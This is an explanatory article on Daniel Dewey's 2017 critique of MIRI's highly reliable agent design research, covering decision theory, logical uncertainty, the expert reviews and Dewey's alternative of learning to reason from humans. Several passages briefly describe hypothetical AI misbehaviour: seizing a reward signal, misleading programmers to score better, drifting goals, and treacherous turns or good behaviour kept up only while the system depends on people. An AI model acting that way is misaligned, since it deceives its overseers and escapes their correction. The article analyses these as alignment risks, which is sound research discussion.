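# Daniel Dewey's 2017 critique of MIRI's highly reliable agent design research

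## What highly reliable agent design is, and MIRI's case for it

Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) is a programme of mathematical research into how an AI system should reason and make decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed it in 2014 and remained its main advocate. MIRI was among the first groups to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its operators intend. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to MIRI while declaring strong reservations about its research. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained those reservations in July 2017 in "My current thoughts on MIRI's 'highly reliable agent design' work", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Colleagues, technical advisers and MIRI staff had read an earlier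 version and disagreed with parts of it, and sometimes with one another. Dewey chose to publish an imperfect version that outsiders could answer rather than keep revising it, and warned that it very likely contained mistakes that Dewey could not identify.

The name "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD) comes from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda that Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote for MIRI. They divided alignment into three problems: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying good goals, and making the agent accept correction when its designers have made mistakes. HRAD is the work on the first problem, and Dewey's post deals only with that. The wider field is now called agent foundations, which *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) defines as the attempt to formalise concepts that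 are still fuzzy, such as intelligence, agency and optimisation.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that making an AI system reliable takes new mathematics as well as testing. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have shown that solution. A system smarter than its designers could find stranger ones, so Soares and Fallenstein also want a formal account of what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system solves it. Researchers can start work on stating the problem now, though they can't explain why a particular system solves it until somebody builds one.

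MIRI wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the end of the game. No computer can carry out that search, but every practical chess program of the following decades used its concepts.

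### The four topics

Two idealised theories came closest to this when MIRI began. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a method of predicting the next bit in a sequence. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that might be producing the bits. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs that contradict the observations are dropped, and the predictions of the rest are combined in proportion to their weights. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds action. On each turn, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward according to the same weighted mixture of programs. Neither theory can run on a real computer, but MIRI also objected that both leave out features of the problem that any real AI system would face. The HRAD topics are largely a list of these omissions. Dewey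 names four of them.

**Epistemology.** Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI stand outside the world and observe it through a single channel. A real AI system runs on a machine inside the world it is trying to model, and somebody can unplug that machine. AIXI cannot represent this situation because its hypotheses are all computable programs and AIXI is uncomputable, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should replace the set of all programs, and the preference for short ones, when the agent is part of its environment.

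Specifying the agent's goal is a related difficulty. AIXI's reward is a signal it observes, so a very capable version would do well to seize control of the signal and neglect whatever it stood for. If its designers instead want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the world, and define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, the agent must find those atoms in a world model that may contain quantum fields and no atoms as such. Dewey adds a stranger problem, which MIRI called the search for a benign universal prior. Some of the programs that Solomonoff induction considers describe worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who might simulate the AI system and shape its predictions to suit themselves.

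**Decision theory.** An agent is supposed to take the action with the best consequences, so it must work out what would happen if it took actions it won't actually take. The standard problem case is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Causal decision theory counts only what an action physically causes, so it holds the other player's move fixed. Defecting then scores higher whatever that move is (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both copies defect and get 1 point. But copies running the same code cannot choose differently, so the only possible outcomes were 3 points each or 1 point each, and following the theory led to the worse one.

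A better theory has to account for the logical link between the two choices, and it is hard to say what counts as a link. Soares and Fallenstein ask about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that matches the agent's choice only 98% of the time. Dewey's description of the topic also includes agents that can predict the AI system, and the requirement that nobody can profit by threatening the system. By 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues had made some progress by constructing programs that read each other's source code and cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will, without becoming exploitable.

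**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Anyone who has not computed the trillion-trillionth decimal digit of pi would put the probability that it is a 7 at one in ten. Ordinary probability theory does not permit that answer, because it treats a reasoner as knowing everything that follows from what it knows, and the digit follows from the definition of pi. The probability must therefore be 0 or 1, which does not help someone who cannot do the calculation. Soares and Fallenstein's own example is a box containing an elaborate contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A person might know every part of the mechanism and still be unable to say where the ball will come out.

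All practical planning is like this, since nobody can trace every consequence of a plan. Dewey pointed out in the discussion under the post that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was in effect handling logical uncertainty. The rules of Go determine the value of every position, but the program estimates values that it could never compute in practice. A general theory would give rules for choosing initial probabilities, keeping them free of contradiction, and improving them as computation continues. Hutter and colleagues had defined one attractive starting point, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski had then shown that no algorithm can even approximate it.

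**Vingean reflection** is the problem of how an AI system that improves itself, or builds a successor, can have grounds for trusting the result. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict anything smarter than oneself. The system cannot work out what its successor will do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to reason in general terms, for instance that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor reasons the same way and so is sound too. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks this argument in formal logic. The theorem implies that a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs cannot certify a successor that uses the same axioms. It could certify one with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.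 MIRI had partial solutions in toy models but no general solution.

Dewey also describes what success would look like. The answers to the separate problems would fit together into a full description of an AI system that pursues a goal in the world, ignoring efficiency. The result would perhaps be recognisable as a repaired AIXI. Ideally, there would also be a rigorous explanation of why no other description will do. Dewey calls this kind of result a complete axiomatic description, meaning a set of axioms that fully captures some aspect of reasoning. Much of the later argument is about whether MIRI needed anything so complete.

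### Dewey's version of the argument

Soares, who was then MIRI's executive director, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that without significant progress on many HRAD problems, advanced AI would very probably cause catastrophic harm. They allowed some chance that another approach would make HRAD unnecessary, but knew of none. Dewey had often come away from conversations about this without a crisp reason for it. The best version that Dewey and Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, could put together goes as follows:

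1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems nobody will be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Developers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide do not really know what they are doing, and will probably make many design mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to leave the system catastrophically misaligned.
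4. So without such a description a catastrophe is likely, and the right way to build advanced AI starts with finding one.

Dewey added that the argument rests on the idea that fundamental understanding helps with problems nobody has thought of yet. It does not depend on any particular way AI might go wrong, or on matching each HRAD problem to a danger.

On this view, HRAD is a kind of basic science. Dewey compares it with the work of Faraday and Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing, who began with a sense that something lacked an explanation and found truths that few could have predicted. Basic science also gives engineers a language for stating guarantees and better ideas of what to test. The comparison makes the argument more plausible but settles little. All of these researchers succeeded, so their examples don't show how often such research succeeds. They also can't show that decision theory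 and logical uncertainty are the right topics to study.

Open Philanthropy's staff spent over 100 hours looking for a more specific argument, through discussions with MIRI, each other and their technical advisers, and by drafting versions themselves. None of the more detailed versions seemed to capture MIRI's views well, and Dewey and other staff members didn't find them very clear or persuasive, so Dewey used the four steps instead.

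Jessica Taylor, who had worked on these problems at MIRI, had publicly given a more detailed version of the case. Taylor distinguishes the reasoning that designers put into a system from the reasoning that arises inside it. In AlphaGo, the designers understand the tree search and the training procedure, but they don't know what algorithm the trained network uses to judge a move. Taylor argues that the first AI systems able to change the world's situation decisively will be good at consequentialist reasoning, meaning that they choose actions by predicting results over long periods and in complicated settings. Ordinary AI development will not produce that ability in the part that designers understand, so it will arise in the opaque part. It will probably come with a more or less arbitrary goal, which would be catastrophic in a powerful system. HRAD is the attempt to find the core of good reasoning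 in advance, so that developers can build it into the part they understand.

This worry is much more specific than Dewey's unknown problems, and people could say which parts of it they doubted. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had prompted the write-up, was most sceptical of its opening premise. He argued that AlphaGo reasons about the consequences of moves without any conception of a physical world, and that the first decisive systems might be similarly narrow. Soares did not think that developers must understand good reasoning to build a highly capable system, and said he would worry less if they had to. He feared that they would build one without that understanding and then find it far harder to align. Taylor conceded that MIRI's choice of topics, decision theory in particular, rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly, which helps explain the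 outcome of Open Philanthropy's 100 hours.

### What MIRI's staff corrected

Soares replied to Dewey in the comments and called the middle of the reconstruction a decent summary of why MIRI gave HRAD priority. He rejected the claim that minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic, and argued instead that designers can make many intuitively small mistakes *early on* that leave the eventual system extremely difficult to align. He compared this to a decision made about the programming language C in the early 1970s, which was to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing the length at the front. The choice looked trivial, but it has caused security holes for decades because so much other software depends on it.

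Soares expected any large piece of software to contain plenty of trivial flaws, and did not think an advanced AI's code had to be bug-free or proven safe before anyone ran it. He thought even a serious flaw would most likely just keep the system from working. Another likely result was misalignment so obvious that the developers would see they must not deploy the system. Soares wrote that if a careful team asked MIRI how the team's project would probably fail, the two leading answers would be that the team would never build general AI at all, or that it would clearly see its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in any reasonable time.

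In Soares's account, careful developers mostly notice the trouble but have no way out of it, whereas the four steps run straight from small errors to disaster. He did not spell out how catastrophe follows from there, though presumably it involves somebody less careful or a team that runs out of time. The correction makes MIRI's position more believable, but it also makes it depend on a claim that the four steps do not contain, that alignment is very hard to add late. Soares called this a big intuition behind the research. It seemed to him particularly difficult to hack together, at the end of development, a way to make sure that a system directs its thinking at the right problems and solves them in the way its operators want.

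Another commenter wondered whether HRAD was attractive because mathematics might let people rule out a catastrophe with certainty. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that this was not one of its researchers' reasons for doing the work. Dewey agreed that HRAD would not provide proof-level certainty and expected every approach to fall well short of it, although he thought a successful HRAD might support formal arguments for some parts of the case.

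Soares also wanted less emphasis on unknown problems. He wrote that MIRI often thought about kinds of failure that are easy to foresee and picked research that would help with many of them at once. MIRI studied logical uncertainty, for example, because any system that reasons realistically about the world will have to reason under it, and people need to understand how the system does so, not because developers who ignored it would have some concrete accident.

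This puzzled Dewey, who asked for an example or two of foreseeable failures that an HRAD topic addresses. To him, the remark about logical uncertainty looked like MIRI was not using concrete failures to decide what to work on, which was how he had understood its approach before the exchange.

The answer listed some failures, such as a system steering towards extreme solutions that nobody had in mind. The quantity a system optimises may also track the intended goal while the system is weak but diverge from it when the system is strong. And a system may have reasons to mislead its programmers if their false beliefs help it score better. MIRI expected HRAD to help with all of these "in a gestalt way". It thought, for example, that a basic grasp of counterfactual reasoning would help people understand the first advanced systems in general, and so deal better with their deceptions and drifting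 goals. There was usually no simple relation between an open problem and a particular failure, but MIRI would have chosen different research if it had expected a very different set of failures.

So foreseeable dangers shape the agenda as a whole, which Dewey's qualification missed. His reading still holds almost entirely for individual topics. It also leaves outsiders with little to check, because if the research helps a little with every failure, nobody can look for its benefit in a particular case.

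### Several arguments under one name

Three years later, people were still unsure what the disagreement was about. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, Issa Rice (2020) sorted the public debate into separate arguments, each with its own point of dispute. Rice and Manheim (2022) turned the result into a paper covering four arguments, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*.

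The most modest of the four is *incidental utility*, the argument that HRAD clears up some matters relevant to safety and is worth having, whatever its rank among research programmes. The other three are arguments that HRAD should be the top priority.

The *deconfusion* argument is that people are confused about what agents, counterfactuals and reasoning under logical uncertainty are, and have little hope of aligning advanced AI until they are less confused. MIRI compares attempting alignment in this state to trying to reach the Moon before anyone has invented calculus. On this argument, an imprecise theory would be enough, or even no final theory, as long as the confusion shrinks. Rice and Manheim classify Soares's "gestalt" remark as a deconfusion argument.

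*Precise specification* requires a theory of rationality exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, using whatever method the theory prescribes. *Prediction* requires a theory that lets people roughly predict the behavior of any agent, including an opaque neural network. Rice and Manheim express the difference with logical quantifiers. If *P*(*x*) means that people can understand and predict system *x* in a satisfying way, precise specification needs *P*(*x*) to hold for at least one advanced system, and prediction needs it to hold for all of them.

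People reject these arguments for different reasons. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that HRAD would ever yield a theory precise enough to still hold when applied first to machine learning and then to advanced AI, rather than just to abstract agents. Others might accept that HRAD could produce a precise theory but deny that anyone could use it. All three arguments for making HRAD the top priority also fail if work on aligning machine learning directly is promising enough. In a comment on Rice's post, Bensinger said that deconfusion and precise specification both sounded approximately right as descriptions of MIRI's thinking, but that prediction did not look achievable in the period when it would matter. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, said that prediction was his main goal. Vanessa Kosoy thought prediction was too ambitious because analysing arbitrary code is almost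 always intractable.

Dewey's four steps combine deconfusion with precise specification. The premise that developers do not know what they are doing and the appeal to basic science are both part of the deconfusion argument. The remedy, a complete description and ideally a demonstration that no other description will do, belongs to precise specification. Rice and Manheim read Dewey's main objection, that even a precise theory might not help to align real systems, as a reply to precise specification. They also suggest that Dewey may have had prediction in mind, an argument they could not find any MIRI researcher making, though Rice had earlier found it hard to tell whether he did. Soares's defence in the comments needs only deconfusion. Doubts about whether complete axioms can ever apply to a working AI system therefore count heavily against precise specification, but much less against the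 claim Soares was defending.

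## Why Dewey doubted that the agenda would help

Dewey doubted that HRAD would produce a description of an advanced AI system that made people confident it was aligned, though he thought they should be very worried without one. He accepted most of MIRI's diagnosis. He agreed, for most or perhaps all of MIRI's reasons, that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason and decide. He also shared MIRI's worry that some advanced systems would reach a point where no one could intervene, and agreed that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic.

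After five years of conversations with MIRI's researchers, Dewey considered them thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record in thinking about existential risk from AI. MIRI had been writing in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few others were. Some of its staff were far more optimistic about HRAD than he was, and he thought 1% was too low a probability that their views were closer to the truth than his. Because MIRI thought HRAD close to indispensable, the chance he gave MIRI of being right set a minimum for the chance he gave HRAD of being very helpful.

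### The numbers

Dewey gave four credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, and they answer different questions.

| Credence | Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | HRAD will apply to advanced AI systems | Nothing stated |
| 20% | HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI around the time any advanced AI becomes possible | HRAD matures, and people do relatively little other alignment research |
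| 75% | Other research, especially training AI systems to reason in ways humans approve, is more promising than HRAD | Nothing stated |
| 10% | HRAD would significantly help | HRAD matures, and people do a reasonable amount of other alignment research |

Dewey put question marks after the 25% and the 75%, and thought the 10% should guide decisions. The 10% is conditional on the research reaching a high level of maturity, so it is not the chance that funding HRAD would turn out well. Anyone who doubted that MIRI would get that far should put that chance lower.

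Multiplying the 20% chance that HRAD helps when there is little else by the one-in-four chance that nothing else looks better gives 5%, half of Dewey's answer. That calculation would be right only if HRAD were worthless whenever an alternative looked better, and if the failure of the alternatives would leave HRAD's prospects unchanged. Dewey believed neither. He thought that parts of HRAD, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, might be necessary for making the alternative reliable, and that serious trouble with the alternative would make him more optimistic about HRAD. He could reach 10% by keeping the 20% for the quarter of cases where nothing else looks better and giving HRAD about a 7% chance in the rest, or by giving it 40% in that quarter and no chance in the rest. Both are reasonable, but Dewey did neither calculation. His numbers are overall judgements, and their precise values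 are not very reliable.

### Would the theory apply to real systems?

Dewey's main doubt was whether people could understand the first advanced AI systems in HRAD's terms. His four reasons all concern the complete axiomatic descriptions that HRAD aims for.

**Lack of precedent.** Dewey had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the obvious candidates, didn't seem to have been applicable either. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, and he could imagine logical uncertainty playing a similar role, but this was a much weaker case than the one he took MIRI to be making. Perhaps nobody had tried hard enough, and he said that serious attempts were most likely to raise his estimate. For example,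 he proposed in the comments to test whether HRAD helps explain how systems like AlphaGo could fail.

Soares found the observation about precedent reasonable. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combines ideas the field was already using, such as complexity penalties and tree search, and the combination adds little for someone who knows the parts. His examples of useful basic theory were the work of Shannon, Turing, Thomas Bayes and Judea Pearl, who developed the theory of causal models. Bayesian arguments help justify machine learning methods, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

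Probability theory is a better precedent than Dewey's argument allows. It is a short list of axioms for one aspect of reasoning, and people adopted them largely because they are desirable, which is close to his own definition. It has been useful without describing any whole AI system. But this one success doesn't show whether a comparable theory exists for self-trust or counterfactual reasoning. Dewey said he was thinking more about the point so that he could respond well.

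Kaj Sotala, another commenter on Dewey's post, suggested a precedent from software engineering. Programs whose processes share data are hard to write because the processes can overwrite each other's changes or wait for each other forever. Engineers therefore use temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "any process that wants a resource will eventually get it". It helps them plan the program and check the result, but it doesn't cover the user interface or memory use. Sotala guessed that a mature HRAD might similarly provide formal requirements for part of an AI system.

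Dewey found the comparison interesting. It answers the demand for completeness well, since an incomplete formal model can be worth having. It is less convincing when applied to machine learning. An engineer who uses temporal logic wrote the processes and knows where they are in the code, but nobody can simply point to where a trained network holds a belief or makes a decision.

Dewey's second reason was the agenda's distance from machine learning. He understood from the literature and from talking to researchers that it would be extremely difficult to relate the leading AI systems of the day to complete axiomatic descriptions. Few researchers thought this promising compared with other theoretical work, and those who had tried it had generally not learned much about their systems.

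MIRI had met a similar objection the year before, when Open Philanthropy asked technical advisors and outside academics to review some of MIRI's papers. One advisor expected future AI systems to reason mostly by heuristics and to use logic only when it was useful, so problems about systems that prove theorems would probably not affect them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that MIRI did not expect advanced AI to be based on logic either, and that it used logic because mathematics has no better tool for handling claims like "this program outputs 7". He added that if a heuristic approximates something that doesn't work, the heuristic probably won't work very well. That is a good reason to study the ideal case if the heuristics in a trained system approximate some ideal that HRAD could describe, but Dewey doubted that they would.

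Soares agreed that, by default, people would not have a strong, principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He thought the real disagreement was that he was more pessimistic than the advisors about aligning such systems without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of system came first. He had in mind a change as large as the move from expert systems, which follow rules people write by hand, to deep learning.

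If Soares was right, HRAD's applicability depended partly on how much HRAD research people did, so a forecast as low as 25% could be a reason to do more. Dewey wasn't sure how much he and MIRI disagreed about applicability. But redirecting a whole field is a lot to expect of a small institute, and Soares traced much of this disagreement to mathematical intuitions that he found very hard to pass on. One commenter under Dewey's post thought it very unlikely that HRAD would draw researchers away from opaque designs, and asked for the best argument that it could.

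HRAD ignores efficiency, so anyone using its results would have to approximate them first, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Dewey said he had not gathered evidence on this. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains a little. One of the three papers, *Inductive Coherence*, gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. An outside reviewer pointed out that its running time is doubly exponential. If the algorithm took 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> steps, it would need about 4 billion at *n* = 5 and 18 quintillion at *n* = 6. The reviewer also suspected that no general method could determine how far an early estimate was from its final value.

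One advisor similarly complained that the guarantee covers only what the algorithm does eventually. A system could satisfy it and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computation. The advisor preferred work like double Q-learning. Q-learning, a popular way of training AI systems by reward, systematically overestimates how good situations are. Researchers understood this fault, designed double Q-learning to fix it, and got better performance from modern systems.

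Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus effort, but thought the machine learning community would do such work without MIRI. He wasn't looking for practical algorithms. To him, "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress because the existing ideals of induction were uncomputable. He is right that this was progress, but it doesn't help with Dewey's problem, which arises when someone replaces the ideal algorithm with one that is practical to run.

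**Mismatched concepts.** Dewey's last reason was that an accurate description of a system may not be useful. It might be possible in theory to describe a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but someone with that description might still not know how the network worked or how it might fail.

Paul Christiano, one of the advisors, pointed out that Solomonoff induction and machine learning share a problem. Both rely on opaque hypotheses, and a hypothesis that has predicted well so far may fail catastrophically in a new situation. Christiano thought that promising solutions would probably work for both, so the problem might connect MIRI's research with mainstream research. But he took this as a reason to work on the difficulties they share, and to give less attention to decision theory, logical uncertainty and other topics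 particular to MIRI.

Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the systems of 2017, and he didn't know how to get much evidence about HRAD in that case. Open Philanthropy had reported a strong consensus among its advisors that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. His estimate therefore depended largely on AI methods changing, and it should fall as deep learning gets closer to advanced AI without such a change.

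### Why so few AI researchers were convinced

Dewey's other main reason for doubt was that HRAD had few strong advocates, even among researchers he considered very thoughtful about AI risk. He would expect a reasonable number of outside researchers to recognize good basic science, even in an unfamiliar style, and to have a practical reason for interest if the work applied to AI systems like those of 2017.

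Dewey's most detailed evidence was the 2016 review. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, and MIRI sent five. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student acted as outside reviewers. Two of the four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the first four results. The outside reviewers did not see the fifth, on a method called logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

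Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative, and some advisors thought versions of the research could have significant value. Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

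The published reviews are more varied than that summary. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar developed a way for a theorem prover to reason about its own proofs, through as many levels as its assumptions allow. The outside reviewer called this an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The paper did not try the method on an actual self-updating program. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, about predicting computations whose results arrive late, received much worse reviews. One reviewer found gaps in the proof, and another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

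Soares agreed with almost all of the second review, and Jessica Taylor had meanwhile posted clarifications of the proof. Soares did not find the reviewed paper or *Inductive Coherence* particularly compelling alone. One gave a way to respect logical relations between claims, and the other gave a way to learn from patterns in them. He thought the important finding was that these two simple methods did not fit together. Working on that conflict had led MIRI to logical induction, a result the outside reviewers had not seen.

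Before the reviews, Soares wrote that *Inductive Coherence* had a 60% chance of a "meh" from outside reviewers and a 20% chance of a "good". He gave the paper on delays only an 8% chance of a "good". MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm for the research is weak evidence about its quality, since they would have reacted much the same to good work. Not all of Soares's predictions were accurate. He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper a 10% chance of a "good" from outside reviewers, and it got the best review of all. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect, but one reviewer said that the proof failed to establish it.

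The reviewers also did not assess MIRI's work on decision theory or on agents that are part of the world they model. Four of the five results they reviewed were about logical uncertainty, and the other was about reflective reasoning.

Dewey knew that MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual way of writing could put researchers off, but he thought this explained only part of their reaction. The reviewers had described the papers thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately, and had praised some of the work. He would not expect this from people who were mainly reacting to style. Other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as how to specify an AI system's values and how to make it accept correction, had attracted Stuart Russell and researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The advisors' assessment was probably Dewey's most important evidence on this point.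 He gave it more weight than the outside reviewers' because he had talked with the advisors at much greater length and believed that they both understood alignment and were strong researchers by ordinary standards.

### How much the lack of support proves

Dewey himself supplied the best counterexample to the inference that work with few expert advocates is unpromising. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, mainly because of conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it and the absence of good objections. Yet it had won far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would expect of very promising work. He kept his high opinion of the theory and attributed the neglect to social dynamics and poor communication. He could have explained HRAD's lack of support among AI researchers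 the same way, but he had no equivalent group of informed outsiders who thought well of HRAD.

That distinction is fair but narrow. The nearest equivalent was the group of advisors, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic of them about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be because he understood alignment more deeply. He is only one person, and he had collaborated with MIRI, but one would expect this pattern if the work takes a long time to appreciate.

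A commenter who had spent four years in machine learning doubted that the AI community's response was informative, because people in the field weren't aware of MIRI's work and its problems and techniques were unfamiliar to them. The commenter expected philosophers to be more receptive because decision theory was already an established subject for them. If Dewey was right that philosophers had overlooked good work in a field they already had, then silence from AI researchers, who had no such field, is even less informative. But this argument applies only to people who never looked at the work, and gives no reason to discount the opinions of reviewers who had read the papers or of advisors who spent a day discussing them with Open Philanthropy's staff.

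Wei Dai, whose earlier work helped to start research on logical uncertainty, pointed out that all four advisors either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it, so they might share a blind spot. Another participant, speaking personally and not for Open Philanthropy, answered that nobody outside MIRI seemed to know its work better than Christiano, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and moved towards machine learning. Dai replied with a list of people from the Agent Foundations Forum, an online forum for this research, who had not been MIRI employees at the time of the grant, including Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy. Both had written or co-written papers under review, so they could hardly have judged those. A panel from that forum would also have had the opposite bias, but one or two forum members could still have tested the advisors' assumptions.

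Christiano's history is a good answer to the charge of ignorance, but it doesn't make the four opinions independent. Their independence matters because Open Philanthropy asked the outside academics whether the results were new, difficult and significant for understanding reasoning, but left it to the advisors to judge whether the work would reduce AI risk. The outside reviews therefore support the finding that MIRI had made limited progress. Dewey's argument depends on the finding that the agenda had little potential to make AI safer, which came from the advisors and Open Philanthropy's own staff.

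## Dewey's alternative, training AI systems to reason in ways humans approve

Dewey lowered his estimate for HRAD from 20% to 10% because he thought a different line of research was more promising and, if it worked, would leave HRAD with little to add. He called this alternative "learning to reason from humans". Most of it came from Paul Christiano's writing, although Dewey meant a broader family of methods and did not claim to represent Christiano's views.

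### The proposal

AI developers usually train a system to produce some result, such as a high score or an accurate prediction, and its way of making decisions emerges as a by-product. Dewey wanted developers to train the decision-making directly. People would demonstrate how they reason about a problem, or rate the system's reasoning, and the system would be trained to reason as they demonstrated or in ways they approve of.

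Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to buy its medicines for less. If developers reward recorded savings, the system may discover that costs look lowest when stocks run out just before the quarterly accounts close. Under Dewey's proposal, developers would collect examples of how good purchasing managers think, such as checking how much of each medicine the wards use, looking for cheaper equivalents and making sure that no ward runs short. To reach a plan to let stocks run out, the system would need a step like "look for gaps in how the hospital measures savings", which the people rating its reasoning would reject.

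Dewey argued that people who were confident in a system's reasoning could also be confident in its decisions, because a very harmful decision would have to result from a series of steps that humans endorse. The system would not search for strange, extreme solutions unless human reasoning endorsed the search. Approved reasoning would also include the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people use when they don't know which theory of knowledge or decision is correct. HRAD requires researchers to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before anyone builds the system, so Dewey expected his alternative to handle unanticipated problems better.

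One weakness is that people can endorse every step of an argument without endorsing its conclusion. Dewey's other safeguard would help. He wanted systems to recognise when they were in an unfamiliar situation, unsure whether people would approve, unsure of the consequences, or about to do something that could cause serious harm. They would then act conservatively and check with people more often. For example, if an unknown factory offers the hospital a cheap heart drug, the system should ask a pharmacist before buying any.

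In a talk the same year, Dewey (2017) described an early experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind as "a really promising research direction". A person rated a series of behaviours shown by an AI system, and the system learned from the ratings. The person was rating what the system did, but Dewey's proposal needs people to judge how it reasons.

### Why Dewey was hopeful

Christiano had argued that the system did not have to imitate human judgement perfectly, and Dewey would have been much more sceptical if it did. Christiano argued that even a system with a very vague understanding of people could guess that they would not approve of its killing the user. He pictured the correct interpretation of human preferences as the centre of a huge crater of good-enough ones. A system that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and this behaviour eventually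 takes it to the centre. Dewey concluded that the learning tasks were not many orders of magnitude harder than tasks AI systems could already do.

This is a good answer to the worry that a system will misunderstand people, but a weaker answer to the worry that it will understand them and pursue something else. A commenter on Dewey's post made the same distinction. The commenter thought a powerful AI was extremely likely to be able to model human preferences, and saw the main difficulties as motivation and learning reliably enough, since mistakes about preferences can do more harm than mistakes in other learning tasks.

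Dewey also responded to MIRI's concern that a lack of fundamental understanding would leave developers exposed to many unknown problems. If it did, he expected some of these problems to show up as failures in earlier, less dangerous systems. Researchers thinking about alignment would notice, and could turn to HRAD if the failures suggested it was needed. He didn't consider this guaranteed. He was fairly sure that some failures would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "treacherous turns", which appear only once a system is very capable. Others might be too rare, come too late, or have no clear connection to HRAD.

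Commenters disagreed about how much warning there would be of misalignment. One pointed out that a misaligned system has a reason to behave well while it depends on human cooperation, so slow progress might reveal nothing. Another replied that a system with many competitors might expect to lose by waiting, and might act early and reveal its misalignment.

Dewey gave three reasons for stopping at 75%:

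- It might be much harder to build an aligned system far more powerful than a human with learned rules of reasoning than with formally specified ones.
- Parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty or a benign universal prior, might turn out to be necessary for reliability.
- His arguments were loose and little work existed on the topic, so there could be problems nobody had thought of.

### Had anyone tried hard enough to refute it?

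Wei Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. Dai estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion. Several people, including some at MIRI, had apparently examined it without writing down their objections. Each might have found a different flaw and thought it tolerable, without knowing how many other flaws there were. Dai considered the approach one of the most promising available, but thought it was much too early to treat it as a reason to value MIRI's work less.

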